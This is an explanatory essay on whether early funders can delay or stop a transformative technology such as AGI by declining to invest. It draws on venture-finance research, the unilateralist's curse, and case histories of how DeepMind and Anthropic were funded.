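# Can early funders slow or stop a transformative technology by refusing to invest?

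## What does it mean to say that funders could stop a technology?

New technologies usually cost money for years before they earn any. Early funders are those who pay for the researchers, laboratories and machines until a technology earns enough to pay for itself. They can be rich individuals ("angel" investors), venture capital funds that buy shares in young private companies, foundations, established companies or governments. Often there are only a handful of them, and they are free to say no. Some people who fear a transformative technology, one that would change economic and political life as deeply as electricity did, therefore see refusing to invest as the easiest way to stop it.

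The current case is artificial intelligence, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Three of the companies trying to build it started with outside funding: DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. The same reasoning would apply equally to a new weapon or a new kind of reactor.

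Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology needs outside money before it earns any.
2. Few parties will supply that money at this stage.
3. If those few decline, nobody else pays.
4. Nobody makes up the lost time later.

If all four hold, a refusal delays the technology. To stop it permanently, every later funder would also have to refuse, even as computers get cheaper, more people understand the science and the project costs less to start.

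The fact that a technology had few funders also doesn't show that nobody would have replaced them. A company stops looking for investors once it has the money it wants, so its list of investors is short even when many others would have invested. Showing that nobody else would have invested requires evidence about the people who said no and those the founders never asked.

### How a research company pays its way

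A company's first money may come from the founders' savings, an angel investor or a grant. After that, it normally raises money in funding rounds. In each round, it creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at one price, which a lead investor usually negotiates. The early rounds are called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. Suppose the investors agree that a company is worth $80 million and put in $20 million. The company is now worth $100 million, the new investors own a fifth of it, and the founders' share has shrunk by a fifth. The company spends the money over a year or two and then raises another round.

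Investors can refuse each time a founder returns for more money. But a founder who finds no buyers at $80 million can ask for $40 million, offer a board seat, cut staff or sell the whole company, and would close it only as a last resort.

Selling shares is only one way to raise money, and the others give funders different kinds of leverage. A grant buys no ownership and the recipient does not repay it, so the donor's influence comes mostly from the grant's conditions and the decision whether to renew it. A lender wants interest and repayment whatever happens, so it prefers borrowers with steady income or property it can seize, which a young research company seldom has. A convertible note combines the two approaches, since it is a loan that can turn into shares. A parent company can also pay for research out of the profits of its other businesses. In that case no outside investor has to approve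 the project, and the premise that the technology needs outside money is false.

Anthropic went public about five years after its first investment. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its founders quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars and launched their chatbot, Claude, in early 2023. Information Age's *Anthropic hits $3 trillion on IPO debut* (the headline figure is in Australian dollars) gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. For roughly its first two years, then, the company had no product on sale and relied on investors' money.

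Whether Anthropic now pays for itself depends on the measure. WGCU reports an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, while Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months. Most of that loss, $94.3 billion, is a change in the value of financing agreements, mainly convertible notes. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the right to convert those notes into shares became more valuable, and the company had to record the increase as a loss, although it spent no cash.

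In November 2026 Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. The company sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion, and its founders sold about 23 million of their own for about $2 billion. Large companies bought a further $26 billion of new shares privately at the same price. Sales of new shares make up the primary market, where the buyer's money goes to the company. Someone who bought shares on the Nasdaq exchange the next morning paid another shareholder, and Anthropic received nothing. Declining to buy there withholds no money from the company directly, but if enough people decline, the share price falls and the company raises less from its next sale of new shares.

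Anthropic also continued to need outside money after it had revenue. Anews puts its commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure at about $895 billion, of which some $70 billion falls due within twelve months. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, and that revenue has to cover all other expenses too. But by then many investors were willing to fund the company. The four-premise argument concerns the earlier period, when a company needs outside money and few will provide it, and that period can end long before the company stops needing the money.

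### Where the objections bite

The most common reply is that refusing to invest does not leave a project without money, because capital is substitutable and someone else will supply it. People worried about AI debated this online in late 2023, while discussing a proposal that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic should shut down.

One side doubted that replacements would appear. It pointed out that believers in AGI had founded these companies when it was a fringe topic that few investors would have funded. An effort of that size needs talent, billions of dollars and leaders with a fixed aim, all in the same place. If the companies closed, their staff would scatter. Some could do research but not run a business. So many would be looking for money at once that investors could be selective, and they would have no particular reason to favour people who wanted to build AGI over those with a product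 to sell next year. On this view, the technology would still come, but perhaps a few decades later.

The other side thought money would be easy to raise. Investors had given billions to worse-run companies, and had backed Uber, which took more than ten years to make a profit. Several venture capitalists already believed in AGI, and Meta and the start-up Inflection AI were in the field. They also argued that a company that closed because its work was too dangerous would show every government how powerful that work was. Some thought funders were the wrong target, because somebody would work out what to do with more and better chips as long as manufacturers kept shipping them.

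Investment since then supports the second side, at least for the period after ChatGPT, but it is much weaker evidence about the years before. People who bought Anthropic's shares in 2026 had already seen chatbots gain hundreds of millions of users. If early funders had refused before any such product existed, later investors would have had no success to copy. Refusal probably has the most effect before the first convincing demonstration, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether the technology will work or whether it is dangerous.

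A different objection is that firms and states compete, so even if refusing to invest ends one project, a rival with its own money could build the technology instead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers at AI companies see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. They have an interest in saying so, since it excuses them from stopping first, but the worry has some basis because Google can pay for AI research from its advertising business and a government can pay from taxes.

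Katja Grace (2022) addresses this objection with a toy game in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Two players with ten units each decide whether to build. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten, but if anyone builds there is some chance that both lose everything. Suppose that chance is 50%. If the other player holds back, building loses one unit on average and holding back loses nothing. If the other player builds, holding back loses ten units and building loses six on average. So each player should copy the other. With these payoffs, building is better whatever the other player does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%.

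Grace says she made the numbers up. She argues that "a rival will build it anyway" does not always hold, because a rival's decision depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. But rivals may put the danger at 5%, and then they will build it even if a funder refuses to invest.

A third group of critics can accept all four premises and still argue that an individual investor needn't bother refusing. The premises concern what happens if all the willing funders decline. If only one fund declines, and it would have supplied a twentieth of the round, the other investors may well fill some or all of the gap. Whether one refusal matters therefore depends on whether others follow and on how replaceable that funder is. A company's only early investor is usually much harder to replace than one of thirty.

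Researchers can also make up part of a delay. If a refusal sets them back three years but chipmakers carry on, they restart with better machines. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises a sharper worry about hardware overhang, which is computing power that already exists when the software to exploit it arrives. The more overhang there is, the faster AI could improve once it works, and the less time anyone has to respond. A delay might therefore give people more time now but make the change more abrupt when it comes.

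This depends on chips improving at the same pace without AI spending, which was plausible when video games paid for graphics processors but is much less plausible now that AI companies are among the biggest customers. Lost time is also not always made up. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is decent evidence that even a hugely valuable technology can go undeveloped for a decade when no one happens to pursue it, though it doesn't test the effect of refusal, since nobody was withholding penicillin on purpose.

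### Four outcomes that people confuse

Whether a refusal to invest would "work" depends on what would happen next. The technology might never be built, or it might be built later. Someone else might build it, perhaps just as soon. Or the same people might build it on different terms, after selling a larger share of the company or giving a new investor a say in what they do. Several of these can happen together, as when a project closes and a less careful rival finishes the work two years later.

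A company's closure is very weak evidence of which of them has occurred. The important measure is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the funder had chosen otherwise. We have to estimate it for the technology as well as for the company.

People also disagree about which outcomes are worth having. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues that superintelligence should never be built. He defines it as autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He writes that slowing down would do nothing about the threat, and that only a worldwide government prohibition can prevent it. Grace had already criticised treating any delay short of forever as no delay. She seems right, even on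 Miotti's own terms, because an international ban would take years to negotiate and a delay would provide some of that time. Her list of ways to slow AI includes persuading researchers, chipmakers and legislators as well as funders.

Investors who share the same fears about a technology can disagree about funding it because someone else might build it if they refuse. Grace reports an objection from the writer Scott Alexander that pressure to slow down mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones get there first. Applied to investing, this becomes the displacement argument, which says that careful investors should fund a dangerous field to take the place of careless ones. Many of Anthropic's first backers faced this choice. The argument assumes that the technology is coming anyway. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has asked his colleagues to rethink the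 idea that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, although he was calling for the whole industry to change course, not for investors to leave it.

The least dramatic outcome of a refusal, and one that is easy to overlook, is that the company raises money on different terms. A company that cannot get money from people who share its aims may get it from people who want something else. According to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss*, Amazon and Google each own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic is also a major buyer of their computing systems. Such investors have a reason to invest that a foundation or a pension fund does not, since part of the money returns to them as sales.

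The most recent appeal to investors came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company unsafe and its pursuit of self-improving AI reckless. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that one signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged would-be buyers to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". Anthropic still sold about 980 million shares, more than the 825 million it had first planned. The appeal had a poor result, but it was not much of a test of early refusal, because by then the company had revenue, famous products and many willing buyers.

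The signatories may not have wanted the same thing. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, they included both people who favour faster AI progress and people who want it slowed. An accelerationist who tells investors to avoid Anthropic presumably hopes that another company will build the technology, while a signatory who wants slower progress may hope that nobody does.

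## When one funder refuses, how much money does the project lose?

When a fund turns down a founder, the founder usually asks someone else. The replacement rate is the share of the withheld money that other funders then supply, and it determines how much the project loses:

money lost = amount withheld × (1 − replacement rate)

Suppose a fund withholds $10 million. With a replacement rate of 0, no other funder replaces the money and the project loses all $10 million. With a rate of 0.5 it loses $5 million, and with a rate of 0.9 it loses $1 million. If the company spends $1 million a month, those shortfalls amount to ten months, five months and one month of work.

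The rate can also be negative or greater than 1. If the refusal scares off a second investor who would have put in $5 million, the rate is −0.5 and the project loses $15 million. If the founder finds another backer who puts in $20 million, the rate is 2 and the project gains $10 million.

The whole field may lose more or less than the project does. Say a second fund replaces $5 million of the missing $10 million with money it had meant for another AI company. The first project is $5 million short, but so is the other company, and AI research as a whole is still down $10 million. If the second fund would otherwise have invested in restaurants, the field is down only $5 million. The fund that refused also still has its $10 million, and if it invests that in a rival AI company, the field may lose nothing. Someone who wants to slow a technology should care about how much the field loses, which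 is much harder to estimate.

Finding a replacement funder also takes time. Angel groups, in which rich individuals meet to hear founders pitch, are fairly quick. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2011) puts the wait between a successful pitch and the investment at one to three months. A founder may have to go through this several times. But research doesn't have to stop in the meantime, and if the company has six months of cash, the main loss may be the founders' time.

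The new backer may then make up some of the lost time:

net delay = months lost looking for money − months saved by having more of it

A refusal can speed a project up if the company then finds an investor who provides more money. For example, a company with 24 months of work left might lose four months finding a new investor, who provides twice as much as the first would have. If the extra staff and computers cut the remaining work to 18 months, the company would finish two months earlier than it would have with the original investor.

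### Why one yes can be enough

The replacement rate depends a lot on how many other people could fund the project. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a problem that arises when several parties can each act alone. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead because it thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the temperature drops for everybody.

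Bostrom and colleagues describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each party sees the true value of the project plus a random error. Even if the project is harmful, each party has some probability p of overestimating it enough to say yes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all n parties say no is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The average opinion may be about right, but the most optimistic party decides, and that party tends to be more optimistic when there are more parties.

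Applied to funding, suppose that each funder has a 5% chance of saying yes and that one yes is enough.

| Number of funders | Chance that the project gets funded | Fall in that chance if one funder, picked at random, drops out | Chance that remains if a funder who was going to say yes refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 4.1 percentage points | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 percentage points | 62% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.03 percentage points | 99.4% |

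Removing a random funder makes little difference to the project's chances, even when there are only five, because that funder would probably have said no anyway. An investor who has already decided to say yes has much more influence. Her money guarantees that the project goes ahead, so if there are four other funders, her refusal cuts its chances from 100% to 19%. If there are 99 others, her refusal hardly changes its chances.

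But many projects need several backers, which makes each refusal more important. If a project needs five of the 100 funders to say yes, it has about a 56% chance of getting them. If one funder is already known to be willing, the chance is 74%, and that funder's refusal lowers it to 56%. When one backer is enough, the same refusal lowers the chance by less than one point. If a project needs every member of a group to agree, one pessimist can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, with too few projects going ahead rather than too many.

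All these figures assume that funders decide independently, but investors read the same news, hire the same experts and ask each other for advice. If they all relied on a single shared estimate, they would all say yes or all say no, and the chance of funding would be 5% whether there were five of them or a hundred. The curse would disappear, but a lone investor who refused for reasons of conscience would also achieve nothing, because whenever the estimate was good enough that she would otherwise have invested, everyone else would want to invest too.

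Real funders are somewhere between deciding independently and all deciding alike. Suppose that each of twenty funders has a 10% chance of saying yes in a boom year and no chance in a slump, and that booms and slumps are equally common. Each funder's average chance of saying yes is still 5%, but the project's chance of getting money averages 44%, rather than the 64% it would be if the funders decided independently. So counting investors exaggerates how many separate chances a founder has. The timing of a refusal also matters, because a founder can replace an investor far more easily in a boom.

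Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a party should set a higher bar for going ahead with a project when it knows that others could act alone. In one version of their model, with four parties, the best rule is for each to go ahead only if its own estimate of the project's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. This works if everyone follows it, but investors who expect to get rich have little reason to. The model also assumes that each party is trying to serve the common good, and that the project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out. People who invest in a dangerous field to displace a careless investor reject the second assumption, because they think it matters a great deal who does the work.

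Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection themselves, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can be real even if unilateral action has done more good than harm overall. The objection doesn't change the funding arithmetic, because one enthusiast among many sceptics can keep a project going whether it is a vaccine or a weapon.

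### How other investors react

A refusal can also change what other funders do. When a respected investor spends weeks studying a company and then declines, others may guess that the investor found weak science or difficult founders, and decline without checking. The warning is stronger when the investor already owns shares, because outsiders assume that existing shareholders know the company best. In these cases the replacement rate falls and can become negative.

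A refusal can also make the company cheaper, which draws in other investors. Take again the company that wants to raise $20 million at a valuation of $80 million, which would make it worth $100 million with the new money. An investor who expects it to be worth $300 million in a few years would expect to triple her money, ignoring any later share sales. If she wants at least four times her money, she says no. But if another funder's refusal forces the founders to accept a valuation of $40 million, the company will be worth $60 million with the new money. She can then expect five times her money, so she invests. The founders still raise $20 million, but they keep two-thirds of the company instead of four-fifths.

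Which effect is larger probably depends on why people think the investor refused. If they suspect that she found a flaw, a lower price may not reassure them. If she says publicly that the technology is too dangerous, she gives them no reason to doubt that it will make money, and may even persuade them that it works. A refusal on ethical grounds is therefore quite likely to let someone else invest at a lower price. The same applies to shares of listed companies, which have far more potential buyers.

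### Is early money decisive?

Companies that get early money usually do better than companies that don't, but this is weak evidence that the money helped, because investors try to pick companies that would have done well anyway. A better test is to compare companies that only just got the money with companies that only just missed it.

Kerr and colleagues did this with the 2001 to 2006 records of two American angel groups, Tech Coast Angels in southern California and CommonAngels in Boston. Their 2010 draft of *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* reports that 64% of the companies that applied to Tech Coast Angels interested no members, while the most popular interested 191. The group had no official cut-off, so they looked for a jump in the funding rate. The group funded 17% of companies that interested 15 to 19 members and 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. A company that interests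 22 angels is probably not much better than one that interests 18, so which side of the jump it lands on is partly luck. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

Across both groups, 130 companies were close enough to the line to compare. Being above it raised a company's chance of getting the angels' money by about 33 percentage points. Companies above the line were more likely to survive, employed more people and were more likely to have a patent. But they were no more likely to raise further money later on. (A simple comparison of funded and rejected companies gives a larger role to the angels' money, with funded companies 27 percentage points more likely to raise money in later rounds, but that figure includes the angels' skill at picking.)

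Kerr and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the rejected companies may have been able to go to other financiers, and that the angels' advice and contacts may have helped more than their cash. In the version published in 2014, they also concluded that financing might not be a central part of what angel groups provide. If they are right, an investor's refusal can hurt a company even when the replacement rate is high, because the next investor may bring the same money but worse advice.

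I would not put the replacement rate near 1 on this evidence, though, and the sample is the main reason.

With only 130 companies and a cutoff that shifted the chance of funding by just a third, a fairly large effect on later fundraising could easily go unnoticed. The sample is also biased toward finding an effect, because Kerr and colleagues left out companies that withdrew their applications to Tech Coast Angels. These companies withdrew mostly because a venture fund had already backed them, and they were the ones that found other money most easily.

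A larger study, *The Globalization of Angel Investments* (Lerner, Schoar and colleagues, 2015), reached a different result. It used the same method on 13 angel groups in 12 countries, with 578 companies near the line. Companies just above the line were 18 percentage points more likely to survive (the average was 73%) and had about 40% more employees. They were also 16 percentage points more likely to raise further money (the average was 29%).

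Lerner and colleagues suggest that start-ups outside the United States have fewer other sources of funding, so losing an angel group's money hurts them more. This is plausible, but they found no clear sign that angels' money matters less in countries with a lot of venture capital, as it should if scarcity were the explanation. Both teams also warn that they studied unusually experienced angel groups. A refusal by a typical angel probably matters less.

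Government grants offer a cleaner test of the effect of money alone, since a grant normally comes without a mentor or a board member. Sabrina Howell studied US Department of Energy research grants to small companies by comparing applicants ranked on either side of the cut-off. Her data cover 1995 to 2013 and include renewable energy, energy efficiency and fossil fuels (Howell 2019, a report for the department). She found that a grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19% (Howell 2014, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*). Grants also led to more patents and revenue, and the effects were stronger for companies that were short of money (Howell 2017, *Financing Innovation*).

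The companies that just missed out on grants did much worse than the winners, so other funders clearly didn't replace all the missing money. This may be partly because of the industry. Cohen et al. (2026) describe energy as a field with thin private markets, high technical uncertainty and long development times, which would also fairly describe AGI research when few investors took it seriously. But 81% of the grant winners didn't get venture capital either, and Howell followed companies rather than technologies, so when a company failed for lack of a grant, a competitor may have built the same battery.

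Howell's results in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* suggest that a modest grant at the start can matter more than a large one later. She reports that the larger second-phase grants had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them. Almost 40% of first-phase winners never applied for the second phase, so the second-phase applicants were not typical.

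A grant might help a company by showing private investors that experts approve of it, but Howell thinks this probably doesn't explain her results. Santoleri et al. tested the idea more directly with European grants and found that companies that received only an official "quality stamp", without any money, did not improve. This is some reason to doubt that investors follow each other's signals very closely. It is only indirect evidence about refusals, though, because a famous investor's refusal may discourage other investors more than a government's approval encourages them.

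### What happens when money is scarce for everyone

One investor's refusal slightly changes the supply of money, while booms and slumps in venture capital change it for every founder at once. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that got their first early-stage money between 1985 and 2004. Of the start-ups first funded in busy quarters (the 75th percentile of activity), 35% failed, compared with 20% of those first funded in quiet quarters (the 25th percentile). But among the companies that went public, those first funded in busy quarters were worth about $54 million more at their IPO. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

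Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors took more chances on unusual ideas in booms, since carelessness alone should have produced more failures without the bigger successes. But a boom may happen because there are more exciting ideas around. To deal with this, they looked at increases in venture funding that came five to eight quarters after successful fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private companies in general, so money can flow into venture capital for reasons unrelated to new technology. The pattern of more failures and bigger successes was stronger for these increases.

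When money is scarce for everyone, strange and risky projects seem to lose out first. A general shortage therefore threatens something like early AGI research much more than a single refusal does. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also point out in their literature review, *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, that booms and slumps can change the terms on which companies get money as well as which companies get it. A large share of investors would have to refuse together to produce the effect of a general shortage deliberately.

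A single refusal, even by one of the best-known investors, has often failed to stop a company. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf recount that the venture firm Bessemer passed on a chance to invest in Google, whose founders were renting a garage from a friend of a Bessemer partner. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and sold its stake for about $4 billion. Bessemer also turned down Apple, Intel and PayPal. These stories are good evidence that one refusal needn't be fatal, but they don't show how often it is, because nobody tells stories about the companies that ran out of money after Bessemer turned them down.

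The same research casts some doubt on the idea that a richer backer speeds up a project. Start-ups from busy quarters raised more money, yet took almost the same time to reach an IPO. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, found that when venture capital surges in an area, start-ups hire more people but also lose them sooner. An IPO date is a poor measure of technical progress, and AI companies can spend extra money on computers as well as staff. Even so, we can't assume that doubling a budget halves the time.

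### When does a delay last?

Better computers can help a stopped project make up lost time, and so can new research and easier money. This is catch-up.

In a made-up example, a project needs ten units of work, and the team can do one unit in the first year. Better computers and other people's discoveries make the work 50% faster each year. If the team starts now, it finishes in about 4.4 years. If it starts two years late, it does 2.25 units in its first year and finishes about 4.9 years from now. Starting two years late therefore delays the technology by about six months.

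Suppose instead that all of the improvement comes from the team's own experience. When the team stops work, the improvement stops too, and the team finishes 6.4 years from now, two years late. So the more progress depends on the team that lost its funding, rather than on outsiders, the longer the delay. Most real projects depend on both. An AI laboratory benefits from faster chips that others design, but it also learns from training its own systems, and a team that breaks up may take years to reassemble.

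It also matters whether anyone else is working on the same thing. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he decided to keep this to himself, but he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. After the war began, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told his colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. His silence could not have held the science back for long, since others could make the same discovery. By contrast, for a decade hardly anyone was trying to develop penicillin.

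Later funding can also make up for an early refusal. A founder who can't raise anything in a slump may find plenty of investors two years later, who may pay for a larger team than the original backers would have. A delay therefore lasts only if funders keep refusing through the next boom or something else changes while the project is stopped. A refusal wide enough to reduce spending on AI chips, and so slow their improvement, might make the delay last.

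## Could the first backers of DeepMind and OpenAI have prevented them?

DeepMind and OpenAI both started before anybody was making much money from AGI research, and each lost the support of an important backer within a few years. DeepMind had very few investors to choose from at first. OpenAI had famous, very rich donors from the day it was announced, but most of the money they promised never arrived.

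### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, Legg had written his thesis on machine superintelligence, and Suleyman had worked on social policy. They wanted to build AGI and had no product in mind. A prominent AI researcher told Hassabis his idea was "just nonsense", according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter article based on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

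Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had argued for years that AGI could destroy humanity, helped Hassabis and Legg find money. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which also draws on Mallaby, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Yudkowsky then introduced both of them to the investor Peter Thiel.

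Yudkowsky's introduction probably mattered less than it seems to in hindsight, because Hassabis was so determined to meet Thiel that he would probably have reached him anyway. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the summit, because Thiel funded it and Hassabis wanted one minute with him. A 2026 blog summary of Mallaby's book (tianpan.co) adds that Hassabis found out beforehand that Thiel had played chess as a boy, and used his minute to talk about the tension between bishops and knights.

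Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, invested in DeepMind in December 2010. Blockworks says it paid $2.3 million for nearly half the company. Mallaby told the podcast host Tim Ferriss that the firm invested $2 million at a valuation of $4 million. Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. That £1.4 million was worth about $2.2 million at the time, so the three accounts roughly agree.

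Other money was available to DeepMind's founders, but there was little of it and it was hard to get. Mallaby writes that no other capital was available, but this can't be quite right, because Hodson's figures leave £600,000 that came from other investors. One of them was David Gammon, an angel investor who made the founders pitch to his wife and three sons before he would commit. Blockworks reports that the founders agreed because they might not raise anything if they refused to humour eccentric investors, and that Hassabis later said he could not have started the company without Gammon.

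Founders Fund could easily have turned DeepMind down. Mallaby told Ferriss that its partners thought London was an absurd place for a technology company. One of them, Luke Nosek, got the investment through by promising to fly over for board meetings. He could do this because Thiel let a partner with enough conviction go ahead without a vote. Thiel thought voting would leave the fund with middling companies that nobody objected to. His policy created the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, since one partner's conviction could be enough for the whole fund to invest. A fund that decided by majority might well have refused.

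If it had, and the other investors had stayed, DeepMind would have had £600,000 instead of £2 million, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or so. Hassabis's other options were poor. Mallaby says Hassabis would happily have done the work at a university but couldn't. Hodson mentions a plan to design games and pay for research from the profits, but Hassabis had reason to distrust it because his game studio had closed in 2005.

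He might not have had to wait long for better ones. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong, says that by late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to put more money into DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Thiel was looking for ideas that other investors ignored, and he evidently thought they were no longer ignoring this one, though the reviewer finds "mainstream" a bizarre word for AGI in 2012 and most people then would have agreed. If Thiel was right, a DeepMind refused funding in 2010 would have had to wait only about two years for money to become easier to find.

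The founders could have given up in those two years, but Thiel doubted that Hassabis would have. He told Mallaby that people like Hassabis have one company in them, and that Hassabis's was the one that would build AGI. A refusal in 2010 therefore had a fair chance of shrinking or delaying DeepMind and a smaller chance of preventing it. Even so, its first backers had far more influence than any of its investors had later.

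### A broken promise and a richer owner

DeepMind raised more money in two further rounds. Elon Musk and Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, became shareholders. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn is often listed among DeepMind's first backers, which he corrects in an online discussion, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

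In 2013, DeepMind hoped to raise $65 million in its third round, which Founders Fund had promised to lead. But as the sums grew, Nosek's partners asked harder questions, including whether DeepMind would ever have a product. Hassabis found this maddening, since he thought AGI would change or replace every existing product. At the last minute, the fund pulled out as lead investor. Blockworks reports that the fund broke a promise to invest $10 million, that Hassabis found a replacement only just in time, and that DeepMind nearly missed payroll.

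Accounts of the rest of the money are harder to reconcile. Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund still invested some money. According to the blog tianpan.co, it contributed $9.2 million, Horizons invested $13.6 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million. The blog is not a very reliable source, and nobody else gives these figures. If they are right, the fund either had promised more than $10 million in all or withheld very little, and the round still ended up about $40 million short. In that case, losing its lead investor hurt DeepMind much more than losing that investor's money did, presumably because other investors took an existing shareholder's retreat as a warning.

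The blog's account of Horizons also shows that an investor may be willing to put in more than its share of a round suggests. DeepMind first offered Solina Chau, who ran the firm, only $2.5 million of the round, although she wanted more. When Founders Fund withdrew, she put in another $11.1 million.

DeepMind sold itself to Google in January 2014. Hassabis gives some support to the view that the refusal caused the sale. He told Mallaby that nearly running out of money was "deeply scary", and that he was fed up with justifying his work to investors. The scare made him look again at an email from Alan Eustace, a Google executive who was assembling AI teams for Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

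But Eustace had written before the round fell apart, so the refusal didn't create Google's interest. MrWeb, citing Forbes, reports that Google had already tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2012. Hodson denies that the company was desperate, writing that it had plenty of cash and that Hassabis didn't need to sell. Both accounts could be true at different times, because the rescued round would have given DeepMind more cash before the deal closed. Page also gave Hassabis a reason to sell that didn't depend on DeepMind needing money. He told him that building a company with computers like Google's could take his whole career, whereas he could use Google's straight away.

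The refusal probably made Hassabis more willing to sell and brought the sale forward. It may also have weakened the main alternative, a rival bid that Musk was working on with Nosek. Musk didn't want Page to control AI, but *Book review* says it was doubtful whether he could raise enough money without Thiel's support. According to tianpan.co, they never made DeepMind's board a written offer.

Facebook had also competed with Google to buy DeepMind, Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and decided against him because Zuckerberg seemed just as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI. If Google had declined on grounds of conscience, DeepMind could still have gone to Facebook.

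Google has never had to publish the price it paid for DeepMind. Efrati reported "more than $500 million", Hodson $600 million and Mallaby $650 million. Founders Fund did very well from the sale. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* uses the company's filings to show that the fund held about 27% of the shares, worth around $164 million at a price of $600 million. The headline is slightly misleading, because the fund had more shares than any one founder but fewer than the three together.

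DeepMind had far more money to spend after Google bought it. According to tianpan.co, it had raised a little over $50 million from investors in about three years. Hodson reports that in 2017, three years after the sale, it spent £200 million on staff alone. Mallaby puts Google's spending on DeepMind's research at close to $10 billion over ten years. That is almost $1 billion a year, or roughly sixty times the yearly average from its investors.

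The refusal caused only part of this increase. If the $65 million round had gone to plan, DeepMind would have had perhaps two more years of independence, and then it would have needed far more computing power than venture funds were likely to pay for. It might have sold to Google anyway in 2015 or 2016. So the refusal may have brought Google's money forward by a year or two, and DeepMind seems to have lost hardly any research time while it looked for replacement funding. On balance, Founders Fund's refusal probably sped DeepMind up.

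It also helped to change who controlled the company. The founders asked Google for an independent ethics board, a ban on military uses and the right to set their own research agenda. Hodson reports that lawyers drew up an agreement giving the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. According to tianpan.co, the board met once, and by 2024 DeepMind researchers were protesting about military contracts. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that the founders got Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and that lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years. Google, which owned the whole company, didn't let them go. A venture fund with 27% of the shares could not have stopped them from leaving, because the founders always had a majority on the board, according to a DeepMind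 spokesperson quoted by Pulse.

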